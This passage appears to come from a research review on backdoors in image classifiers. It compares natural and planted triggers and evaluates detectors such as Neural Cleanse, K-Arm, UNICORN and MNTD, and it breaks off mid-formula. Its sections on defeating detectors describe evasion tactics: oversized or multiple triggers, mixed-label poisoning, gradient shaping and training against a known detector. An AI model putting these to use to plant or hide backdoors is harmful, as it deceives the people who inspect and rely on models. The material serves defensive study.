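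As a control, Qiao and colleagues ran the same search for all ten classes of each model. The patches' average success rate was always above 94.3% for the attacker's target class and below 5.8% for the other nine. Both figures come from the same network and the same search, so general fragility in the network can't explain the difference. A weakness specific to the target class could explain it, since most of the models had the same target, but further tests on CIFAR-100 with randomly chosen targets make this unlikely.

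The approach scales badly with patch size, since a 3 by 3 patch has 27 colour values and a 30 by 30 patch has 2,700. When Sun and colleagues applied Qiao's method to their ImageNet models, the patches it produced worked 36% to 65% of the time, less often than the original trigger in every case. Qiao and colleagues also assumed that the searcher knows the size of the trigger.

The range of triggers that activate a backdoor probably depends on the attacker. Nguyen and Tran, for instance, trained their model to ignore triggers moved from one image to another. But more than one research group has found alternative triggers, including Abad, Franch and colleagues in 2026.

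### Clean models respond to small patches too

To attribute an attack's success to poisoning, researchers have to show that the same attack fails on a clean model. Sun and colleagues therefore ran their method on clean classifiers. In the workshop version, a clean ImageNet model misclassified 8.04% of pictures with one patch and 1.84% with another. These are error rates, because a clean model has no attacker's target, but they limit how many pictures a patch could have sent to any one wrong class. The result for TrojAI models is much weaker. Two clean classifiers still labelled more than half of the patched images correctly, so nearly half could have been misclassified.

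However, these tests show only that this method fails on clean models. It relies on a person finding a suspicious spot, which clean models usually don't have, whereas a search that adjusts every pixel of the patch to fool the model doesn't need a visible clue.

Tao, Wang and colleagues (2022) ran searches of that kind in *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models*. They downloaded 56 models that, as far as anyone knows, nobody had poisoned. Forty were image classifiers for ImageNet or CIFAR-10, and most of the rest processed text. For each type of trigger, they wrote a general formula with adjustable numbers, then used an optimiser to find numbers that made the model misclassify pictures while keeping the change small enough that a person would still recognise them. They found 315 such weaknesses, with at least one in every model and an average of between five and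 six per model.

The clearest example is a patch for a clean VGG16, a standard ImageNet network. The patch covers about 22 by 22 pixels, or 0.9% of the picture, and made the network assign 93.82% of the 50,000 validation images to one class. The patches that Sun and colleagues used covered about twice that area. A clean network can therefore be about as easy to control as their poisoned ones, if somebody searches hard enough for a patch.

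Some of the natural triggers change the whole picture. One adds high-frequency ripples that look like raindrops or waves, and patterns of this type made 20 models assign pictures to a single chosen class with an average success rate of 89.40%. Others work only on pictures from one class. In a clean DenseNet-161, a small network that drew a different patch for each picture caused every tested cat to be classified as a bird. The figure of 315 counts all of these types together, so it is a better indication of how common natural triggers are than of how dangerous any one of them is.

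Tao and colleagues go further and say that clean models are sometimes more vulnerable than poisoned ones, because natural triggers can be smaller. The VGG16 patch is about a fifth of the size of a planted trigger in another ImageNet model, but this difference doesn't show which model is easier to control. The attacker chose the planted patch by hand, while an optimiser made the natural one as small as it could. The same optimiser might have found an equally small or smaller patch for the poisoned model.

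They trace the natural triggers mainly to the make-up of the training data. *Natural Backdoor Datasets* uses "natural" differently, for objects that become triggers only after someone changes the labels. Those are planted backdoors, so they give no evidence about clean models.

A clean model can also pick up a shortcut that needs no patch at all. Reese and colleagues give the example of a classifier for aerial photographs that has seen playing fields mostly next to schools. A military base with a football pitch might then pass for a school, and its owner could build a pitch for that purpose. To look for such shortcuts, they trained a classifier on satellite pictures of about 60 kinds of facility and compared its error rate on one class under different conditions. If the model gets m of n pictures wrong under one condition and m′ of n′ under another, the score is

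S = (m/n − m′/n′) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n + 1/n′)),

where p = (m + m′)/(n + n′) is the overall error rate. A score beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual by chance in a single comparison.

For military facilities, pictures taken between 8 and 9 in the morning scored −14.3 against pictures from the rest of the day. Reese and colleagues tried many time windows and kept the most extreme score, which inflates it, but hardly enough to explain −14.3. The cause is harder to establish because their method assumes that time of day, region and cloud cover are independent, and in satellite pictures they probably aren't. The morning pictures may come from places where military facilities look different.

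### The same search on clean and poisoned models

Reese and colleagues also ran the comparison missing from Tao's study. They optimised patches in the same way against the clean and poisoned models from round 11 of TrojAI, which classify traffic signs pasted onto background scenes. They used three patch sizes and placed the patches either on the sign or in the top right corner of the picture. Each search started from a randomly chosen class of sign, and they repeated it five times per model.

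Large corner patches worked well on nearly every model, clean or poisoned. They covered 48 by 48 pixels of a 256-by-256 picture, about 3.5% of its area, and the model apparently relied mainly on them. Small corner patches of 16 by 16 pixels typically worked less than 20% of the time. Across all sizes and positions, success rates were similar for clean and poisoned models, though poisoned models were slightly harder to fool on average.

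The exception was a tail of very high success rates for small and medium patches, which appeared only in the poisoned models. The small patches covered 5% to 15% of the sign, much like the planted triggers. Of the small patches that worked more than 80% of the time on poisoned models, 73% sent the sign to the attacker's chosen label when the search had started from a class that the attacker had given a trigger. For other starting classes, the figure was 18%. Most of the patches that reproduced the planted behaviour looked like the original trigger, unlike those in Sun's experiments. When Reese and colleagues removed the patches that shared a starting class or a final label with a planted trigger, the two groups of models looked alike again.

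A patch of random noise, a plain black patch and a traffic sign from outside the training set all did worse than an optimised patch, although black patches on the sign sometimes still worked. So a patch does more than cover part of the sign, and finding the right pattern requires a search.

This fits Qiao's results well. Poisoning adds a strong weakness around the planted rule, which a stranger can find and use. The round 11 results give no sign that it makes the model easier to control in general, so "fundamentally broken" is too broad. A stranger who doesn't care which mistakes the model makes may gain little from the poison if a slightly larger patch would work on a clean model, but one who wants the attacker's particular mistake gains a lot. Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses can be serious enough to worry about, though they are usually less severe than planted triggers,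 which the TrojAI team designed to work nearly every time.

### Does resistance to adversarial examples help?

*On the Trade-off between Adversarial and Backdoor Robustness* (Weng, Lee and Wu, 2020) reports that making networks more robust to adversarial examples also made them more vulnerable to backdoor attacks. The usual way to make a network robust to adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which the training program keeps computing such examples and adds them to the training data with their correct labels. The result suggests that natural triggers and planted ones are different weaknesses, since a network that resists adversarial examples should also resist backdoors if they were the same.

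The finding may not hold for all backdoors. According to the NeurIPS (2020) meta-review of the paper, robust networks rely on different features from ordinary ones and therefore pick up triggers more readily in clean-label attacks, where the triggers always appear with the correct label. Consistent with this, Sun and colleagues couldn't plant the label-consistent backdoor on ImageNet by following the published steps, and succeeded only when they started from adversarially trained networks.

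Later findings are mixed. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) cites several studies in which models more robust to some kinds of adversarial attack were more vulnerable to backdoors. But *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Backdoor Attacks* finds that adversarial training can protect against certain trigger patterns, depending on the type and size of the changes used in training. Tao and colleagues suggest that it wouldn't help in general because it usually covers changes too small to see, whereas a trigger may be plainly visible as long as a person would still label the picture correctly.

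Adversarial training changes how a model responds to triggers, so it can distort a comparison between clean and poisoned models. Reese and colleagues found some evidence of this. In most TrojAI rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors wrongly flagged the same 4% to 14% of clean models. These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training than the other clean models. The pattern didn't hold in every round, and the researchers did not establish that the misjudged models contain natural triggers.

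### Why the data alone can't settle the question

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) show in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that without assumptions about how the training data should look, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a naturally occurring feature, so no method can detect backdoors in general. They therefore argue that better experiments alone would not remove the difficulty of separating planted triggers from natural ones.

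The 500 stop signs with a yellow square and the label "speed limit" show why. An attacker may have put them in the training set. But the same pictures could come from a hypothetical country where road crews turn old stop signs into temporary speed-limit signs by sticking yellow squares on them. There the labels would be correct, and a network that ignored the square would misread the signs. The pictures and labels are the same in both cases, so any procedure that uses only them has to give the same answer for both. If the training is the same too, the finished networks are identical, and inspecting the weights doesn't help either.

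To tell the two cases apart, an inspector needs outside knowledge, such as the fact that no country marks its signs this way. Khaddaj and colleagues find that existing defences rely on assumptions of this kind, often unstated. Many depend on the poisoned examples being outliers in the training set, so they have little evidence to use when the poisoned pictures don't stand out. Khaddaj and colleagues instead assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data, and derive a detection method with theoretical guarantees that hold as long as this assumption does.

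The assumption is plausible for a typical attack, since an attacker wants the trigger to override everything else in the picture. But an attacker who accepts a less reliable trigger can violate it. Tang and colleagues' patch still worked on 38.85% of images after they sharply cut the weight of triggered pictures, which may be enough for someone who can try several times. Tao's VGG16 patch works 93.82% of the time, but it doesn't refute the assumption, because an optimiser designed it to fool the finished network and it need not correspond to anything in the training pictures.

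Khaddaj's impossibility result concerns an inspector who doesn't know where the data came from. It doesn't prevent researchers who plant a backdoor themselves from measuring how much control the poison adds, because they know which data they poisoned and can train a second network without it.

### What a clean-model control has to match

The relevant measure is the success rate on a poisoned model of a patch made by someone who doesn't know the trigger, minus the success rate on a clean model of the best patch from an equally thorough search. In Sun's study with volunteers, the difference was 91 percentage points (97% versus 6%). With the optimised patches of Reese and colleagues, it was roughly zero, except for patches that overlapped with a planted trigger. The results can differ this much because they depend on several choices, and a fair control has to hold each of them fixed.

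- **The training.** The clean model needs the same architecture, starting weights, ordinary pictures and amount of adversarial training as the poisoned one, so that the poisoned pictures are the only difference. The number of classes has to match as well. It is usually easier to push pictures into a given class when there are only two, so a patch that controls a two-class model is less remarkable than one that controls a 1,000-class model.
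- **The search.** Both models should face the same patch size, position, budget and number of attempts. If a person picks the patches, they shouldn't know which model is poisoned. The search also has to be good enough to find natural triggers where they exist, or a low score for the clean model means very little.
- **The class.** A stranger attacking a clean model is free to pick whichever class is easiest to reach. A fair test therefore compares the attacker's target class with the same class in the clean model, and also the easiest class in one model with the easiest class in the other.
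- **The measure.** Researchers should report the share of pictures that go to one particular wrong class, for both models, and the share that goes there without any patch. They should also choose the patch on one set of pictures and measure it on another, since the best of several patches always looks a little better on the pictures that were used to pick it.

Two clean models from different training runs probably have different natural triggers, so comparing one clean model with one poisoned model isn't enough. The difference between clean and poisoned models should be larger than the difference among clean models.

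The round 11 test comes closest to this standard. Reese and colleagues applied one search to both groups and separated out the patches that overlapped with planted triggers. But they compared whole groups, and the models varied in their training settings, including the strength of adversarial training. Qiao's comparison between classes uses the same network and search throughout, but it lacks a clean version of the network to show how the target class behaved before the poisoning. One would have been easy to add, because Qiao and colleagues planted all 51 backdoors by briefly retraining the same clean network. Running the search on that network, and on a copy retrained just as long without the trigger, would show directly how much of the 94.3% comes from the poison.

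## Detecting a backdoor by reconstructing its trigger

Qiao's comparison of the ten classes within one network suggests a way to detect backdoors without a clean version of the model. If a small pattern can push pictures into one class, but every other class requires a much larger pattern, the first class is probably the attacker's target. Trigger-reconstruction detectors search for the smallest pattern that works for each class and check whether one is much smaller than the rest. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competition, although it needs a lot of computing.

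Trigger reconstruction works best on the backdoors it was designed to detect, in which a small fixed patch makes the model assign images of every class to a single target class. Later methods handle more kinds of trigger, but some flag so many clean models that a positive result is weak evidence of a backdoor.

### How Neural Cleanse searches

*Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) gave the approach its standard form. Its detector needs the model's weights and some correctly labelled clean pictures, but no poisoned pictures or knowledge of the trigger.

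A single pattern that makes a clean model classify pictures of every other sign as "speed limit" usually has to be large, because it must override everything else the pictures show. In a poisoned model, if the attacker's trigger works on all pictures, the smallest pattern that makes the model choose the target class can't be larger than the trigger. Wang and colleagues also assume that attackers keep their triggers small to avoid notice. If so, the target class should need a far smaller pattern than any other class.

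For each class t, the search adjusts a mask m and a pattern d to minimise

loss(f((1 − m)·x + m·d), t) + λ·|m|

over the clean pictures x, where |m| is the sum of the mask values. The altered picture (1 − m)·x + m·d is an ordinary patched picture, except that the mask can take any value between 0 and 1, so the optimiser can fade a pixel in or out gradually. The loss is low when the altered pictures go to class t, and the second term penalises large masks. If λ is too large, the search returns a tiny pattern that doesn't work, and if it is too small, the pattern spreads over the whole picture. The program therefore keeps adjusting λ so that the pattern shrinks while still working on more than 99% of the pictures.

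### The outlier test

The search produces one mask size per class, and the detector then tests whether the smallest is abnormally small. It computes the median absolute deviation, which is the median distance of the sizes from their median. Multiplying this by 1.4826 makes it comparable to a standard deviation if the sizes follow a normal distribution. The anomaly index of a class is the distance of its mask size from the median, divided by the scaled deviation. Neural Cleanse flags a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median.

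Suppose a ten-class model has mask sizes of 14, 62, 70, 75, 78, 80, 82, 85, 88 and 95. The median is 79, and the distances from it are 65, 17, 9, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 9 and 16. The median of these distances is 7.5, so the scaled deviation is about 11.1. The class with a mask size of 14 has an index of 65 / 11.1, or about 5.8, so the detector flags it. The class with a mask size of 62 has an index of about 1.5 and passes. With an ordinary mean and standard deviation, the flagged class would score only about 2.7, because its small mask lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation.

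Wang and colleagues justify the threshold by saying that a class with an index above 2 has more than a 95% probability of being an outlier. But the detector tests every class, so the chance of a false alarm grows with the number of classes. If the mask sizes in a clean model followed a normal distribution, at least one class would fall below the lower threshold in about 21% of models with 10 classes and 63% of models with 43. These figures are rough because real mask sizes can't be negative and may not be normally distributed. *CSO-LLM* (2026), a detector for language models, adjusts for the number of classes, K. It flags a top score s when 1 − G(s)^(K−1) is below a chosen level such as 0.05, where G(s) is the estimated share of clean classes that score below s.

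### Results on six poisoned networks

Wang and colleagues tested Neural Cleanse on six poisoned networks, whose tasks ranged from recognising 10 handwritten digits to recognising 2,622 people's faces. They poisoned four of them with the BadNets method, using a white square that covered about 1% of the picture as the trigger. The other two came from the work that introduced Trojan Attack, a method that designs the trigger to produce a strong response in chosen units of the network. Those triggers covered 7% of the picture.

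All six poisoned networks had an anomaly index above 3, and their clean counterparts were all below 2. The detector found the right target class every time, but in a face-recognition network with 1,283 classes it also flagged 23 others. If the sizes of the reconstructed triggers were normally distributed, about 29 classes would fall below the threshold by chance, though the clean version of this network had none. The detector also worked when the researchers replaced the white square with one of random colours.

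Six networks is a small sample, and the two from Trojan Attack share the same clean original, so the evidence about false alarms comes from only five clean networks. Later tests on more clean models found many more false alarms.

### Why a working pattern need not be the original trigger

The reconstructed patterns triggered the backdoor in more than 97.5% of pictures, slightly more often than the originals did. They were also smaller, as the table shows. Size is the sum of the mask values, so a fully covered pixel counts as 1.

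| Poisoned network | Original trigger | Reconstructed pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 16 | 12.0 |
| Road signs | 16 | 14.7 |
| 1,283 faces | 25 | 22.8 |
| 65 faces | 576 | 171.1 |
| 2,622 faces, square trigger | 3,481 | 311.2 |
| 2,622 faces, watermark trigger | 3,598 | 574.2 |

In the first four networks, the reconstructed pattern appeared in the same place as the white square and looked roughly like it. In the last two, which Trojan Attack had poisoned, it appeared somewhere else and looked different. It also activated the units most closely tied to the backdoor less strongly than the original trigger did. For the square trigger, their average activation was 17.11 with the original trigger, 8.10 with the reconstructed pattern and 2.14 on clean pictures.

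The search optimizes for any small pattern that works, and nothing in its formula refers to the attacker's trigger, so it drops pixels the network doesn't need. The network may also have learned a family of working patterns, as Qiao found, and the smallest may not be the one the attacker used. A high success rate doesn't show that the reconstructed pattern is the attacker's trigger, because the search selects for success.

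A working pattern therefore shows only that the model has a weakness towards one class. If that class needs a much smaller pattern than the others, someone may have planted a backdoor there, but a natural trigger could have the same effect. To confirm that the pattern is the original trigger, the inspector would need the trigger itself or some of the poisoned pictures. Detection doesn't require this confirmation, since a detector only has to find the target class. Confirmation matters more for repair, because training a model to ignore the reconstructed pattern may leave the original trigger working.

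### The cost of searching every class

On one graphics processor, Neural Cleanse averaged 14.6 seconds per class for the network that recognizes 1,283 faces, or 5.2 hours in total. Wang and colleagues estimated that fully analyzing more complicated networks, such as the two from Trojan Attack, would take up to 17 days. They reduced the 5.2 hours to 1.3 by stopping every search early, then continuing only for the 100 most promising classes and another 100 chosen at random. The target class still had nearly the same anomaly index.

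Search time rises much faster with the number of classes if the trigger works on only one source class. The inspector then has to search every pair of source and target classes, about 1.6 million pairs for 1,283 faces. At 14.6 seconds per pair, that would take about nine months.

Artificial Brain Stimulation (ABS), a detector from 2019, avoids searching every class. It feeds clean pictures to the network, raises the activation of internal units, and checks whether the network then puts all the pictures in the same class. If it does, ABS searches for a pattern that strongly activates those units. This works only if the stimulation identifies the right units. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) describes a poisoned model in which the unit carrying the backdoor ranked 134th, while the researchers' run of ABS followed up only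 the top ten. ABS classified all their ImageNet models correctly but averaged only 69% on TrojAI models. Several of the researchers had helped develop ABS, so they probably ran it properly.

K-Arm borrows from the problem of a gambler deciding which of many slot machines to keep playing. Each machine corresponds to a trigger search for one class, or for one pair of source and target classes. K-Arm first spends two rounds on each search. In every later round, it has a 30% chance of picking a search at random. Otherwise, it continues the one that looks most promising because its pattern is already small or is shrinking quickly.

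The random choices help because early results are often misleading. In samples of 100 poisoned models from each of four TrojAI rounds, the target class had the smallest pattern in only 60% to 70% of models after the first two rounds of search. That share eventually rose to about 90%.

K-Arm saves further time by ruling out unlikely target classes before the search. A network trained to send pictures of many classes to the target tends to give the target class a raised score even on clean pictures. K-Arm therefore keeps only classes whose score is in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean pictures. On ImageNet, this reduced 1,000 candidates to about 20. Across seven ImageNet models with a trigger that worked on every class and seven clean models, K-Arm averaged 224 seconds per model, compared with about 61 hours for Neural Cleanse.

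An attacker who knows about the check can train the network to keep the target class's score low. On ten models, this reduced the detection accuracy of Shen and colleagues' method from 100% to 40%, but it also reduced the models' clean accuracy from 80.0% to 65.5%, which a buyer might well notice.

K-Arm also tests for clean classes that merely look alike. If two road signs differ only in their central symbol, one small pattern can turn the first into the second, and another can do the reverse. A planted trigger normally works in only one direction. Comparing both directions raised average accuracy on three TrojAI rounds from 78% to 89%. An attacker could presumably defeat the test by planting a trigger in each direction.

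Searching longer does not always improve detection. Shen and colleagues found that Neural Cleanse did worse partly because it searched clean classes for so long, which often turns up a small natural pattern that resembles a backdoor.

### Smaller patterns from a better search

Neural Cleanse multiplies the mask by the pattern and has to adjust both at once. *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning* (Tao, Shen and colleagues, 2022) shows that the search often gets stuck in a solution that no small adjustment improves. The resulting masks contain many values below 0.1, which barely change a pixel but are needed for the pattern to work. In one clean CIFAR-10 model, Neural Cleanse had to change 725 pixels to make the model classify 66% of aeroplane images as dogs. When the researchers removed the faintest changes, the success rate began to fall quickly once about 150 changed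 pixels were left.

Their own method has no mask. It gives each colour value of each pixel two adjustable numbers, b⁺ for making it brighter and b⁻ for making it darker:

x′ = x + 255·u(b⁺) − 255·u(b⁻), where u(b) = ½(tanh b + 1).

The program then clips the result to the valid range. The function u rises from 0 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends, so the search tends to either leave a pixel alone or change it a lot. A penalty on the total change keeps most pixels unchanged. In the aeroplane example, this method needed only 39 pixels and reached a success rate of 83%.

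On ImageNet, the patterns found by Tao and colleagues' method changed a few hundred pixels and took about four minutes each to find, while those found by Neural Cleanse changed more than 25,000 pixels and took about nine minutes. Counting changed pixels overstates Neural Cleanse's disadvantage, because its formula penalises the sum of the mask values, so a faint change adds very little to the penalty. These patterns were also for clean models. A better search shrinks the patterns of clean classes too, so it improves detection only if the target class's pattern shrinks more than the others.

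That seems to happen more with some backdoors than with others. When Tao and colleagues built their search into K-Arm, its accuracy on 300 TrojAI models rose by only two percentage points. But on four networks with WaNet's warp trigger, Neural Cleanse gave anomaly indices between 1.03 and 1.74, while their search gave indices between 2.25 and 3.15, all above the threshold. Tao and colleagues explain that the networks had learned to react to small features of the warped pictures, such as curly lines, which a compact pattern could imitate. A patch search can therefore detect a backdoor whose real trigger isn't a patch, though the pattern it finds looks nothing like that trigger.

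### Searching for triggers that are not patches

A photo filter changes nearly every pixel, so no small mask can describe it. Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, therefore let the search choose a different way of representing the picture. Their formula for a triggered picture is

x′ = φ⁻¹((1 − m)·φ(x) + m·d),

where φ converts the picture into another representation and φ⁻¹ converts it back. A filter or warp that affects the whole picture may amount to a small change in the right representation. Two neural networks learn φ and its inverse while the search adjusts m and d.

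The search has so much freedom that it could find changes unrelated to a backdoor, so UNICORN adds constraints. The mask may cover only about 10% of the new representation, converting a picture there and back must leave it almost unchanged, and the triggered picture must look similar to the original. UNICORN also selects about 10% of the activations in a late layer from a triggered picture, takes the rest from an unrelated clean picture, and requires the network to still classify the result as the target class. This constraint is based on the observation that a successful trigger overrides whatever else the picture shows. On one network design, the reconstructed triggers worked on an average of 94.25% of pictures with this constraint and 64.56% without it.

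UNICORN's advantage over Neural Cleanse was largest for triggers that aren't patches. In a CIFAR-10 comparison, Neural Cleanse's patterns worked on 92.40% of pictures when the original trigger was a patch, but only 61.90% when it was a warp and 55.83% when it was a reduction in the number of colour levels. UNICORN's worked on more than 99% in all three cases. These figures come from models known to be poisoned, so they don't show whether the same search would also produce a working trigger for a clean model, which would cause a false alarm.

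In *Improving the Sensitivity of Backdoor Detectors via Class Subspace Orthogonalization*, Yang, Miller and Kesidis (2025) found that UNICORN wrongly flagged clean CIFAR-10 models in 48% of trials. The flexibility that lets it reproduce a warping trigger probably also lets it find natural weaknesses in clean models.

BTI-DBF, a method from 2024, instead starts by learning which activations the network uses to classify clean pictures. It then trains a generator to alter pictures so that those activations stay largely unchanged while the others shift, which avoids a search class by class. The inspector doesn't need to know the type of trigger, but the method works only if the backdoor is reasonably separate from the network's ordinary features. In its original form, BTI-DBF flagged every clean model that Yang and colleagues gave it. They added a threshold to reduce the false alarms, but even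 their strictest setting flagged 60% of the clean CIFAR-10 trials and missed most of the models poisoned with an ordinary patch.

### Backdoors that break the assumptions

The simplest way to defeat Neural Cleanse is to use a larger trigger. In the worked example, a backdoor with a mask size of 62 would have passed as clean. When Wang and colleagues enlarged the white square on road signs, detection failed once the square exceeded 14 by 14 pixels, about 19% of the picture. The limit depends on how much of an image must change for the network to assign it to a clean class. It was 18% for digits and 39% for the network that recognizes 1,283 faces. A solid square that large is easy to see, but a faint blend or warp can cover the whole picture without being noticed.

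Searching for a shared trigger assumes that one pattern works on every image. In a network like Nguyen and Tran's, the trigger differs from image to image, so there is little for such a search to find. Shen and colleagues still identified all eight poisoned models of this kind that they tested, with no false alarms on eight clean ones. They used K-Arm's check for raised scores, which doesn't reconstruct a trigger.

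If the trigger works on only some source classes, a search over pictures of all classes has to find a larger pattern that also changes how the network classifies pictures the trigger doesn't affect. Wang and colleagues instead searched every pair of classes and found the backdoor in a digit network, which has few pairs. An ordinary search often catches these backdoors too, because a trigger planted for one source class tends to work on others. Yang and colleagues designed an attack to stop the trigger from working on other classes by also adding it to pictures of those classes with their correct labels. For a patch on CIFAR-10, this cut Neural Cleanse's detection rate from 94% to 48%, and for a single-pixel trigger from 78% to 10%.

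Using several triggers for the same target class doesn't hide the class, because any one of them is enough to make the pattern reconstructed for that class small. But each search returns only one pattern. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares in different positions as triggers, a single run found one of them. An inspector who stops after one run will know the target class but not how many triggers it has.

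An attacker can also plant backdoors for several target classes, which can defeat the outlier test even when every search succeeds. Suppose five backdoored classes have mask sizes of 12, 14, 15, 16 and 18, and five clean ones have 80, 82, 85, 88 and 95. The median is then 49 and the scaled deviation about 51, so no class scores above 1. Wang and colleagues found that detection became very difficult once more than eight of 43 road-sign classes had a backdoor. The poisoned classes still had smaller masks than all the others, and a person could have noticed the problem by inspecting the mask sizes and patterns.

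Reconstruction also assumes that the search can reach the trigger. These methods repeatedly make small adjustments that lower the loss, so they fail if no sequence of small improvements leads to the trigger. In *Gradient Shaping*, Zhu, Tang and colleagues present a way to strengthen backdoors against such a search. A failed search is therefore weaker evidence that a model is clean when the attacker may have prepared for the search.

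### Strong natural features and the newest detectors

Clean classes can also violate the assumptions. Some have one strong feature that distinguishes them, and adding a small pattern that imitates it can make the model misclassify pictures from other classes as that class. This causes a false alarm in a clean model, and in a poisoned model it can hide the backdoor because the target class no longer stands out.

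Yang and colleagues address this by suppressing each class's own features during the search. Their reasoning is easiest to follow for a linear classifier, which scores a class by multiplying the input by a list of weights. Under the kind of training they consider, the weights for a clean class are a weighted sum of that class's training examples. If the search uses only inputs perpendicular to all those examples, the class's score is zero. The target class's weights also include a contribution from the poisoned pictures, and any part of it that isn't a combination of the class's own examples can still affect the score, so only the target class can have a positive score.

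A deep network doesn't separate features this neatly, so the method uses a penalty instead of a strict rule. It learns from about ten clean pictures per class which activations in a late layer matter for recognising that class. It then penalises candidates during the search if their activations resemble those of the clean pictures. Any detector that searches class by class can add this penalty, which Yang and colleagues call class subspace orthogonalization (CSO).

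It worked best with MMBD, an earlier detector that constructs a whole input for each class rather than a pattern to place on pictures. MMBD measures how far each class's score can rise above the next highest score. A planted trigger usually makes this margin abnormally large for the target class.

The table gives the CIFAR-10 results in percent. For clean models, it shows how often the detector raised no alarm. For poisoned models, it shows how often the detector raised an alarm and named the right target class. The BTI-DBF results use the more sensitive of its two thresholds. The last two columns are for a patch that works on one source class. In the first of these, the patch was planted with false labels only, and in the second, the additional correctly labelled pictures were used as well.

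| Detector | Clean | Patch | Warp | Per-image trigger | One source class | One source class, mixed labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 72 | 90 | 26 | 44 | 94 | 48 |
| UNICORN | 52 | 54 | 56 | 34 | 80 | 56 |
| BTI-DBF | 0 | 72 | 34 | 32 | 84 | 60 |
| MMBD | 86 | 82 | 90 | 76 | 66 | 40 |
| MMBD with CSO | 96 | 92 | 88 | 84 | 96 | 70 |

Each figure comes from ten models with five runs each, so one unusual model can shift a result by ten points. The difference between 88% and 90% on warps is therefore too small to be meaningful, but the improvement from 40% to 70% in the last column is less likely to be due to chance. CSO with MMBD was also the best combination overall on the other datasets, although on road signs it raised false alarms in 14% of clean trials and found only 36% of the per-image triggers. On CIFAR-10, a warp limited to one source class remained very hard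 to detect, with a detection rate of 20%.

Yang and colleagues deliberately made the attacks hard to detect by using the lowest poisoning rate that still gave a high attack success rate, which weakens the backdoor's signal in the network. For patches, UNICORN's detection accuracy was 54% at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, compared with the 95% its developers reported at 5%. A detector's success on heavily poisoned models is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work against an attacker who uses no more poison than necessary.

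False alarms also make a high detection rate less useful. On a 40-class version of Tiny-ImageNet, Neural Cleanse detected the backdoor and identified the correct target class in every trial with a BadNets patch planted through false labels alone, but it also raised an alarm in 90% of trials with clean models. It could help an inspector find the target class of a model already known to be poisoned, but it would be nearly useless for deciding whether a model is poisoned.

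Yang and colleagues also tried to defeat their own method with a trigger made of features that belong to the target class. They blended pieces of a dog's face into other pictures and labelled those pictures "dog". CSO with MMBD still detected the backdoor in 90% to 100% of trials, depending on the strength of the blend. Other researchers may still find a better way to hide a trigger among a class's own features.

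Researchers have since extended reconstruction to larger models. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) examines CLIP models, which match pictures with text descriptions, after an outside company has adapted them to a customer's task. It searches for a faint pattern for each class using about 1,000 unlabelled pictures from outside that task, so the inspector doesn't need the customer's data. It still requires the model's weights and a list of possible target classes.

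## Detecting a backdoor from weights, activations and incoming images

Trigger reconstruction gives an inspector a pattern to look at, but it requires a long search and depends on assumptions about the trigger's form. Other detectors look for side effects of the backdoor by examining the model's weights and outputs, the activations its training images produce, or the images it receives in use.

Some of these detectors need only milliseconds per model and make few mistakes on models like the ones their developers used. They tend to do worse on unfamiliar models and on attacks that leave a fainter trace. A clean result from any one of them is therefore limited evidence that a model is safe.

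### Learning from examples of poisoned models

A detector can be a trained classifier that takes models rather than images as input. *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes one called MNTD. The inspector first trains thousands of small "shadow models" for the same task as the suspect model, poisoning half of them. A second network then learns to tell the poisoned models from the clean ones.

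The second network uses only a model's outputs on ten special inputs, not its weights. For a ten-class model, those outputs are 100 probabilities, which the network turns into one score. The inputs start as random noise. The training program calculates how a small change to each input would affect the score, and adjusts the inputs and the second network together until clean and poisoned shadow models give clearly different outputs. Checking a suspect model then takes ten queries, so even a customer of an online service could do it if the service returns probabilities.

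Since the inspector doesn't know the attacker's trigger, the program generates a new random one for each poisoned shadow model. It varies the trigger's position, pattern and transparency, as well as the target class, and poisons between 5% and 50% of the training pictures.

Xu and colleagues trained 4,096 shadow models for each task, using 2% as many pictures as the full training set. The clean shadow models were 39% accurate on CIFAR-10, but MNTD still reached an AUC of 0.92 for patches and 0.95 for blended triggers. On handwritten digits, its AUC was above 0.99 for both. Preparing the digit detector took about 14 hours, and checking each suspect model then took 2.6 milliseconds.

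The CIFAR-10 test was probably easier than a real inspection. The suspect models were about 61% accurate, compared with 94.7% for the clean network that Tajalli and colleagues trained, and the attacker poisoned at least 5% of the data. Yang's tests of other detectors at low poisoning rates suggest that an attacker who poisoned less of the data would be harder to catch.

MNTD did generalise to some attacks that its shadow models didn't include. Its AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.99 when the trigger shifted every label to the next one instead of sending all pictures to one class, and also 0.99 for an attack that retrains a finished model without access to its training set.

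Changing the task data or the network design hurt detection more. When Xu and colleagues trained the shadow models on similar photographs from Tiny-ImageNet, the AUC for CIFAR-10 patches fell from 0.92 to 0.83. For classifiers that tell dogs from cats, they left the suspect model's design out of the shadow set and got AUCs between 0.81 and 0.90, each based on only 32 suspect models. A version of the detector trained only on clean shadow models had an AUC of 0.64 on CIFAR-10 patches and did no better than guessing on blended triggers in digits. The detector therefore needs both clean and backdoored shadow models, which should resemble the suspect model.

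An attacker who knows the second network and its ten inputs can add the detector's score to the training loss, which pushes the poisoned model towards answers that look clean. This attack always worked against the standard version. To counter it, Xu and colleagues give the second network fresh random weights that the attacker can't know, and tune only the inputs. Against attackers who prepared for this version with random weights of their own, the detector's AUC on CIFAR-10 was 0.95 for patches and 0.76 for blended triggers.

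### Reading the weights directly

Several TrojAI teams trained classifiers to detect backdoors from a model's weights, without images or queries to the model. Some summarised each layer with simple statistics, such as its largest weight and the spread of its weights. Others used singular values, which measure how strongly a layer stretches its input in different directions.

One method described by Reese and colleagues treats each individual weight as a possible clue. It subtracts the weights of a reference model from those of the suspect model and rescales each block of weights. It then keeps the 25 blocks that best separate clean from poisoned examples, and the 1,000 most informative weights within them. If T is the list of these weights, the estimated probability that the model is poisoned is

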